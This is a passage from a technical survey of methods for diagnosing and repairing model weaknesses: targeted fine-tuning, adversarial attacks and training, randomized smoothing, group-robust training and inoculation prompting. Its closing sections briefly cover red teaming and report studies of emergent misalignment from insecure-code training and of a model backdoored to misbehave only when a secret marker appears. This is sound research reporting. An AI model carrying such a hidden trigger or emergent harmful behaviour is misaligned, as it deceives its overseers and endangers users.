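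They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model that can read charts, on examples that emphasized the two weak steps, matching and value extraction. They trained another copy on the same number of examples chosen at random from the benchmark. The last row of the table comes from ChartQA, a separate benchmark of questions about charts.

| Test | Before | Random examples | Diagnosed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
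| Reading the legend | 75.5% | 80.3% | 83.6% |
| Matching | 52.9% | 61.5% | 69.0% |
| Value extraction | 43.6% | 49.0% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning | 47.1% | 55.1% | 52.1% |
| All LegendBench questions | 58.0% | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| ChartQA | 83.8% | 82.7% | 84.3% |

Random examples produced about two thirds of the overall gain on LegendBench, so comparing only with the original model would have overstated the benefit of diagnosis. The diagnosed examples helped most with matching. They added only 1.7 points on value extraction, which they also targeted, and did 3 points worse than random examples on reasoning. The lower reasoning score is natural with a fixed budget, since more examples of one skill leave room for fewer of another.

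The ChartQA row shows the risk of overfitting to the diagnostic benchmark. Training on random LegendBench examples raised the LegendBench score but lowered the score on ChartQA's real charts by about a point. Training on the diagnosed examples raised the ChartQA score, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that it improved the underlying skill. But the gain was only half a point in one small model, and they report no variation between runs.

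Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, made a similar comparison at the technology company Tether, with a 460-million-parameter model that runs on a phone and answers questions about images. A much larger teacher model generates questions about an image, grades the small model's answers and updates a list of weaknesses, which it uses to plan the next questions. It also draws more images from sources on which the small model often fails. The list began with weaknesses the researchers expected, and the teacher added others they had not expected, such as gibberish in arithmetic.

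The researchers then trained specialist versions of the model on data targeting the weaknesses they had found, and others on random samples of the same size. On document reading, the best version trained on targeted data scored 72.5, compared with 70.3 for the best version trained on random data and 70.9 for the starting model. In the other three areas, training on targeted data changed the starting model's score by 0.2 points or less. The targeted data also included material written by the teacher. If the random samples did not, some of the difference in scores may come from that material.

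The loop improved the model less than ordinary data did. Broad training on many kinds of images had already raised the model's average over 17 benchmarks from 54.9 to 60.0. Training on specific skills raised it to 61.3, and merging the diagnosed specialists into one model raised it to 62.3. The loop may be most useful at this late stage, when adding more general data improves the model little.

### Missing skills in the training data

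Developers can also look for gaps before they train. Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, present a system called GoalCover for this purpose. A language model asks the developer questions about what the trained model should do and divides the goal into subgoals. For a medical assistant, one subgoal might be expertise in cardiology. Another language model, acting as a judge, then scores how well each training example supports each subgoal, from 0 to 1:

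coverage of a subgoal = sum of its scores over all examples ÷ number of examples

For subgoals with low coverage, GoalCover summarizes the judge's explanations and suggests what to add.

To test it, the researchers used lists of keywords to remove one kind of content at a time from three datasets. They report that coverage fell by 25.6% on average for the targeted subgoals, compared with 2.1% for the others. The six targeted results they list actually average 31.9%, but either figure shows a clear difference:

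| Content removed | Targeted subgoal | Coverage before | Coverage after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills that mention money | Preserving amounts of money | 0.577 | 0.400 | −31% |
| Bills about healthcare | Healthcare terminology | 0.232 | 0.022 | −91% |
| Machine-learning code | Machine-learning libraries | 0.090 | 0.076 | −16% |
| Web code | Web frameworks | 0.141 | 0.128 | −9% |
| Cardiology questions | Cardiology expertise | 0.068 | 0.050 | −26% |
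| Drug questions | Drug information | 0.048 | 0.039 | −19% |

These scores are a judge's ratings of the data, and no model was trained on the altered datasets. The experiment shows that the judge detects the removal of all examples with words like "cardiac", but not that a model trained on the remaining examples would be worse at cardiology.

Coverage is also an average, so it measures how common a kind of example is, whereas a model may need a certain number of them. When the researchers removed the bills that mention money, only 25.4% of the dataset remained. Coverage of healthcare terminology rose from 0.232 to 0.281, even though the sum of the healthcare scores fell by about 69%. The opposite error can occur in a large dataset, where coverage may be very low even though there are thousands of good examples, more than enough for a model to learn the skill.

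A second experiment did train a model, Qwen3-14B, to summarize government reports for financial readers. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes answers that a judge scores highly more likely. The original model scored 3.21 out of 5. It reached 3.77 after training on 9,216 ordinary examples, 4.12 on the 4,375 examples that GoalCover classified as relevant, and 4.20 when the researchers added 2,209 generated examples aimed at the gaps. The filtered set did better than the full set with less than half the data.

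But a language model supplied the reward during training and the same kind of score in the final test. The trained model could have learned to produce what this judge scores highly, such as a certain style or level of detail, without writing more useful summaries. Ratings from people or an unrelated judge would help rule this out. Hashmi and colleagues rescored their final model's answers with three judges, two of which were not used in training, and it kept its lead over competing models.

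A judge's errors also limit the diagnosis. The teacher in VisionPsy-Nano can't list failures it doesn't detect, and a CRAFT group may look weak because the judge misapplies a criterion. If the same model then writes the training examples, those examples may pass its mistakes on to the model being trained.

### Failures that training cannot repair

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Fastino Labs that runs the whole loop automatically. In one mode, the system takes a log of a deployed model's answers, each judged right or wrong, and groups the failures. It labels each group "fixable" or "external". External failures have causes that new training data would not fix, such as badly written prompts and ambiguous questions. For each fixable group, the system writes new inputs that should trigger the suspected weakness and tests the model on them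 before generating any training data. This is another way to avoid training on a weakness that appeared by chance.

Some failures remain even when the prompt is clear and the weakness is real. One of the system's test cases uses a log of 798 wrong answers and 702 right ones from a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A training example can teach the model which river flows through one city, but it does little to help with a question about a different city. The failures may all belong to one group, "missing facts", without sharing a skill that the model could learn from a few hundred examples.

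Developers also can't add every fact to the training data, because a small model can memorize only so many. Atreja and colleagues cite a 3-billion-parameter model's inability to memorize factual knowledge as an example of a limit that more fine-tuning can't remove. When the system concludes that it has reached such a limit, it lowers its target score and stops early. Developers then need a larger model or one that can look up the answer.

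The system's conclusion could be wrong because, as with inoculation, a plateau can also come from poor examples or training settings. Training a larger model on the same data would be a useful check.

Atreja and colleagues report that their system improved or preserved performance on all seven simulated logs, while naive retraining lowered it by up to 43 points. Naive retraining is a weaker control than retraining on random data of equal quality. The logs contained increasing amounts of deliberately bad data, and naive retraining used all of it, so much of the difference may come from removing wrong answers.

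The system retests each new model on all the logged failures, but the model's training data includes corrected versions of failures from the same log. Unless the developers keep some of the failures out of training, a model may score well only because it has memorized the corrections.

### Damage to other skills

A repair can make a model worse at something else, and an average can hide the loss. CRAFT gave Qwen3-8B a slightly higher finance average than random data did, but the model scored 12.7% on FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings, compared with 21.8% with random data. On TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text, it scored 36.5 compared with 48.8. Gains on three tests of classifying financial text offset these losses in the average. A developer who wanted a model to analyze company accounts would have been better off with the random data.

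Training can cause damage that none of the regular benchmarks reveal. While VisionPsy-Nano's benchmark average rose from 54.9 to 62.3, the model became more likely to get stuck repeating itself. On 395 prompts that called for long answers, this happened 4 times before training and 17 times after the specialists were merged. Most of the benchmarks require only short answers, so the model had little chance to get stuck on them. Hashmi and colleagues then paired the model's own answers to the same prompt, one that ended properly and one that repeated, and trained it to prefer the first. The number of stuck answers fell to 1, and the benchmark average did not change.

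Pioneer Agent tries to prevent such losses in two ways. When it improves a model that has already been fine-tuned, it takes 10% to 20% of the new training set from the old one. It also retests a sample of inputs that the model previously got right, and its rule allows no more than two new errors. The retest protects only the skills that the sample covers, so a sample of short answers would not have revealed VisionPsy-Nano's repetition either.

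## Comparison with other adversarial and robustness methods

Researchers made Waterbirds, a common test of shortcuts in image recognition, by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly but misclassify every image in the two small groups.

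Inoculation by fine-tuning could show whether a few more images of waterbirds on land would help this network. Other methods also alter inputs or retrain a model, but they have different purposes, and the network could do well on some of them while still ignoring the bird. In the table, a failure means that the model fails the test or, for training methods, that the training doesn't have the intended effect.

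| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Output | What a failure implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation by fine-tuning | Can the model learn what it lacks from a few examples? | Challenge examples and the ability to train the model | Original and challenge scores for each sample size | The model, the examples or the training settings may be at fault |
| Small-distance attack | Can a tiny change alter the answer? | Usually the model's gradients | An altered input | The answer is fragile, for an unknown reason |
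| Adversarial training | Can training make tiny changes harmless? | All the training data and a lot of computing | A new model | The network may be too small, or the attacks used in training too weak |
| Randomized smoothing | How far can an input change before the answer might? | The model's answers to thousands of noisy copies | A guaranteed distance | There is no guarantee, but the answer may still be stable |
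| Distribution-shift test | How well does the model do on a different kind of data? | Labeled data of that kind | A score | Some difference in the data matters |
| Group-robust training | Can one model do well on every known group? | A group label for each training example | A new model | The model may have memorized the small groups |
| Last-layer retraining | Does the model already represent a feature it isn't using? | The model's last layer and a small balanced dataset | A new last layer | The feature is missing, or the last layer can't read it |
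| Red teaming | What unwanted behavior can testers provoke? | Access to the system | A list of failures | The system has at least one weakness |
| Inoculation prompting | Can the model learn from flawed examples without picking up the flaw? | Control over the fine-tuning data | A new model | The prompt may not bring out the unwanted trait |

### Attacks within a small distance

An attacker usually fixes how far an input may change and searches for the worst version within that distance. For images, the limit is often a maximum change ε to each number in the picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe two standard searches. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

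x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each step, the operation Π brings the image back within the limit:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's answer because their effects add up. For example, a hypothetical classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small color photograph, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cat" if the sum is above zero. Changing every number by 8/255 in the worst direction, which a person would barely notice, moves the sum by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only 0.02. A network can therefore cope well with ordinary noise and still be easy to attack.

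A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better search might have worked. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that it always ended at a similar loss. They conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, though they can't rule out a few isolated points with much higher loss.

Text has no equivalent of a change in an image's brightness too small to see, so attackers usually limit the number of words they change or look for a universal trigger that works on many inputs. Attacks are the right test for a system that someone has a reason to fool, such as a malware detector.

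### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network practice on such attacks. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes. The inner part finds the change δ in S that raises the loss most, which is an attack, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that loss. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network and then updates the network on the altered images with their original labels.

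If the loss were close to zero for every allowed change, no allowed attack could succeed. Adversarial training doesn't prove that the loss is this low, because PGD only approximates the worst change. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10 classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack. They found that a network needs to be much larger to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images, so low accuracy under attack may only mean that the network is too small.

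Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, use a version called TRADES, which balances two goals:

loss = error on the ordinary image + β × difference between the outputs for the ordinary and attacked images

A larger β puts more weight on stable answers and less on correct ones.

Adversarial training and inoculation by fine-tuning both train a model on inputs it gets wrong. But the purpose of inoculation is to explain a failure, and the improved model is a by-product. Inoculation uses at most about 1,000 fixed challenge examples, whereas adversarial training attacks every training image again in each pass because the network's weak points change as it learns. For example, 100 passes over the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would require 5 million attacked images.

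The stopping rules also differ. Liu and colleagues stop when the score on the original development set no longer improves, and they compare sample sizes to find how few examples are enough. Mouton and colleagues choose the stopping point by accuracy on attacked validation images. Successful adversarial training therefore doesn't show whether 100 examples would have been enough.

### Guarantees from random noise

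Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every change up to a certain size, including those no attacker has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for this method when the noise follows a normal distribution. It works in four steps:

1. Make thousands of copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
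2. Run the original classifier on every copy.
3. Give the most common label as the answer.
4. Calculate a cautious lower estimate p of how often the classifier gives that label.

If p is above 0.5, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.5. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the range of noisy copies, so the majority can't change suddenly.

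On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. The radius is the straight-line distance between two images, treated as lists of numbers between 0 and 1. A change of this size could move one color value of one pixel by half its range or, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, move every value by about a third of a level on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

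The classifier has to recognize very noisy images, so newer versions first clean each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this as the state of the art. But the diffusion model's estimate of the noise can be wrong, which produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle these images and reports new best results on three standard datasets, including ImageNet.

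Two problems remain, according to *LipNeXt* (2026). Because p is an estimate, the certificate is occasionally wrong, usually in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and certifying each image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs. *LipNeXt* instead limits how quickly the network's output can change with its input, which gives a guarantee without sampling.

The guarantee also covers only the kind of change its designers chose. *CluCERT* (2025) extends smoothing to text by randomly masking words and replacing them with similar ones, so it addresses changes to a few words. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the image in a prompt but not the accompanying text. Certification is worth the effort when a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the designers can state in advance which changes an attacker could make.

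Neither adversarial training nor certification would expose the network that relies only on the background in Waterbirds. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels doesn't turn a lake into a forest, so the network's answers could be very stable. A classifier that called every bird a landbird would be certified as robust on every landbird image, for perturbations of any size. Both methods check only that an answer stays the same, so a test like a contrast set, in which the correct answer changes, is needed to expose such faults.

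### Relabeled attacks

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the closest connection between attacks and training data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, such as how furry the animal looks. With two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

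It is robustly useful if it still correlates after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

average of [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but stops being reliable when an attacker makes small changes to them. Suppose a faint texture averages +0.02 in photographs of cats and −0.02 in photographs of dogs, while a measure of face shape averages +1 and −1. An attack that can shift either value by 0.05 can reverse the sign of the texture's average but barely changes the face-shape measure.

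Ilyas and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks rely on such faint patterns because they help with classification. They tested this in five steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary images.
2. Assign each training image a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always turning "cat" into "deer".
3. Attack the image so that the network gives the target class. To a person, it still looks like a cat.
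4. Label the image with the target class.
5. Train a new network only on these images, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Simplified version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Every training label in the last two rows looks wrong to a person, yet the new networks did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned what cats look like from those images would label every cat a deer and score close to zero, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from patterns in the tiny changes.

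These patterns also help explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Among five network designs, attacks on the first network more often fooled those that learned more from the relabeled images, which would happen if the networks relied on the same faint patterns.

The faint patterns are not quite a dataset weakness, because they also appear in the test images, as the ink marks do in the skin images, and using them raises the original score.

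### Replies to the relabeling experiment

Several researchers published replies a few months later. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed a problem with the random targets. An attack toward "deer" can make an image look very slightly more like a deer, through changes that a person could recognize if the changes were stronger, and a network could learn from them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) answers that the fixed rule avoids this problem, because under that rule the visible features of each image still point clearly to the wrong class.

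Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one network without fooling others. His search pushed the target network toward the wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the right one. He then repeated the relabeling experiment on CIFAR-10 with a fixed rule:

| Attack | Fools a newly trained network | After relabeled training: correct class | After relabeled training: class given by the rule |
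|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned nothing useful about the true classes from Nakkiran's attacks, but relied on the visible features and classified most cats as deer. These attacks exploit quirks of one trained network, while ordinary PGD uses at least some patterns that belong to the data. Even with PGD, the new network in Nakkiran's version of the experiment followed the visible features more often than the faint ones.

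Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data has no fragile features. His images were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A large network trained until it fit nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. Either stopping earlier or correcting the labels would have prevented the failure, so it came from the combination of training method and data.

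Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule out such quirks or to blame the dataset alone. They claim that removing the quirks would not be enough, because networks would still learn the useful but fragile patterns. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turn the distinction into a measurement. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and compare the copies' average output before and after the attack:

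score = (distance between the outputs for the original and attacked image) ÷ (typical distance between outputs for ordinary images of the two classes)

A score near 1 means that the attack changed something all the copies rely on, and a score near 0 means that it exploited a quirk of one network. On CIFAR-10, many of the weakest successful attacks exploited quirks, while most of the stronger ones changed shared features. Attacks that exploit quirks are also easier to undo. After a random flip, crop, small rotation and color change, 86% of the images from attacks designed not to transfer went back to the correct label, while 95% of those from ordinary attacks kept the wrong one.

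This check is useful for tracing an attack to the training data, because a quirk of one network probably can't be traced there. But it assumes that different runs learn nearly the same thing. BERT's runs differed so much on HANS that a low score there could just mean the copies had learned different rules.

### Whether the data is the main cause

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. They rebuilt each training image to keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attack, which they took as evidence that fragility comes partly from the dataset.

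The resistance was small. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the network trained on rebuilt images classified 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They found that the rebuilt images still contain fragile features, which would explain the difference. If so, the experiment didn't fully remove the suspected cause, and its weak result doesn't rule out that the data is responsible.

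Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the fragile patterns, or non-robust features, are. They made datasets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods with robust features kept 79% of its usual accuracy, while the worst with non-robust features kept 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. But they extracted these features from networks trained with labels, so the other methods may have their own fragile features that this test would miss.

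Another explanation attributes adversarial examples more to the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Suppose 50 features each overlap by 0.2 with the feature for "cat". Raising each of them by 0.1 then raises the cat feature by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, even though the picture contains nothing catlike.

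In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap generally made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. Their evidence from a real image network is weaker, because they could measure overlap only indirectly and couldn't change it directly. They think superposition could also explain the relabeling result, because an attack would activate mixtures of features that are useful in their own right. If they are right, fragility comes partly from limited capacity, and changing the data alone may not fix it.

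*Natural Jammers* (2026) investigates whether non-robust features can also mislead a network on ordinary photographs that no one has attacked. If so, these features would be relevant to everyday errors as well as security.

### Ordinary distortions and new data

Distribution-shift tests measure a model's accuracy on data that differs from its training data, but they don't search for the worst-case inputs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced one such test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of distortion, including blur, fog and several types of noise, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each.

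Robustness to attacks sometimes helps with such distortions. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on five sets of small medical images. These are the results for two of them, with accuracy averaged over the classes:

| Images | Training | Ordinary test | Distorted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
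| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Mouton and colleagues also repeated the relabeling experiment with random targets, and the new networks did well above chance on all five sets. On tissue slides, the network scored 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. They conclude that fragile features help on familiar images but hurt on distorted ones, and that the choice between the two kinds of training should depend on where the system will be used.

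Adversarial training brought no gain on one of the five sets, and the images were only 32 pixels wide. Mouton and colleagues also did not try training on ordinary distortions such as blur, which is simpler and might have closed much of the gap. On other photographs, adversarial training has helped against some kinds of noise but reduced accuracy in simulated fog and at low contrast.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with networks trained on distorted images. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, didn't prepare a network for uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of every pixel, though the two look similar to people. An inoculation experiment with only salt-and-pepper noise would have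 suggested that the networks could learn to handle noise in general.

A distribution-shift score can mislead for another reason, which is that the new images may simply be harder. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, correct for this by comparing a model with others of similar ability:

effective robustness = score on the new data − score expected from the model's original score

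The expected score comes from a curve fitted to many ordinary models. Suppose ordinary networks that score 76% on the original test typically score 63% on the new data, and those that score 88% typically score 80%. Network A scores 76% on the original test and 67% on the new data, and network B scores 88% and 80%. A has the larger performance gap, 9 points compared with B's 8, but it has 4 points of effective robustness because it scores 67% on the new data rather than the expected 63%. B has none because it scores exactly as expected.

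Taori and colleagues found that most techniques for improving robustness, including those that worked on artificial distortions, gave little or no effective robustness on photographs with naturally occurring differences. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception. A distribution-shift test is the best choice when developers know where they will use a model and can collect examples there, but they can't learn from it which of the many differences between the original and new data caused a drop in performance.

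### Known groups and unused features

If researchers already suspect a particular shortcut, they can divide the training data into groups according to whether the shortcut works. Group-robust training then minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: max over groups g of [ average loss on group g ]

In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land would matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land whenever the waterbirds had the higher loss. The formula resembles the one for adversarial training, but the worst case is a whole group of real examples instead of a tiny change to one image, so the method addresses shortcuts directly.

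Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this often fails without further precautions. A large network can memorize all 56 images, which brings the loss on every group close to zero and leaves the method nothing to improve. Limiting the size of the parameters more strongly, or stopping training early, made the method much more effective. They also applied it to MultiNLI, grouping the pairs by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word, and accuracy on the worst group rose too.

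Group-robust training suits developers who want a better model and can label the groups. It reveals less about the cause of the original failure, because it retrains the whole network. If the new model recognizes waterbirds on land, the old one may have lacked the necessary features or had them but not used them.

Last-layer retraining can separate these two cases. A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs them to choose a label. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the last layer on a small dataset in which every group was equally common.

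Suppose the last layer receives one number for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and calls the image a waterbird if the weighted sum is positive:

| | Weight on the bird | Weight on the background | Sum for a waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1 | 3 | 1 − 3 = −2, wrong |
| After retraining | 2 | 0.2 | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, right |

Retraining helps here only because the earlier layers had learned to recognize the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this simple step matched or beat much more complex methods on standard tests for reliance on shortcuts. The networks had learned both the useful and the misleading features but had given the useful ones too little weight.

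This is close to the missed connection hypothesis that Min and colleagues proposed for BERT, in which the model has grammatical information but doesn't apply it to inference. Chien and Kalita give the same explanation for pairs such as "When the students fought the secretary ran" and "The students fought the secretary", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second. Their larger BERT was right on only 15% of these pairs.

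Last-layer retraining would test that explanation more directly than inoculation, which changes all the parameters and could teach the model something new. Only a positive result would be clear, because if retraining didn't help, the information might still exist in an earlier layer without reaching the last one. The method takes little compute, so a researcher who has the model's parameters and some examples of each group could try it before any larger repair.

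### Red teaming

In red teaming, people or other AI systems try to make a system do things that its developers want to prevent, such as giving dangerous advice. Testers may use any approach that a real user or attacker might, so they can find problems that no one thought to build a test for. Each success proves that a weakness exists, but the number of successes is a poor measure of how common the problem is in normal use, and testers who find no weaknesses may only have missed them. Red teaming is most useful before a release and as a source of suspected weaknesses, which researchers can then investigate with a challenge set.

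### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is used to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data, not to diagnose a failure. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school math questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they instead put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out during testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

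Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the Spanish answers unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. A second experiment supports this. They taught a smaller model that a character called Alice answers in capitals. A prompt that relied on this association suppressed answering in capitals only after the model had learned it.

The method also works on more serious problems. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this side effect, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

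Inoculation by fine-tuning adds correctly labeled examples to the training data. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, keeps the flawed answers and adds a request for the flaw to the training prompts, so that the model will show less of it when no one asks for it. Inoculation prompting suits developers whose training data is useful but has a flaw that they can describe but can't easily remove.

An inoculation prompt has to describe the unwanted trait accurately. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a secret marker appeared in the user's message. Telling the model during training that it was evil did little to prevent this, but telling it that it was evil only when the message contained an unusual marker was effective, even without naming the marker. The trait can also remain after inoculation succeeds. Some models trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt still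 gave harmful answers when told in a later prompt that they wrote insecure code.
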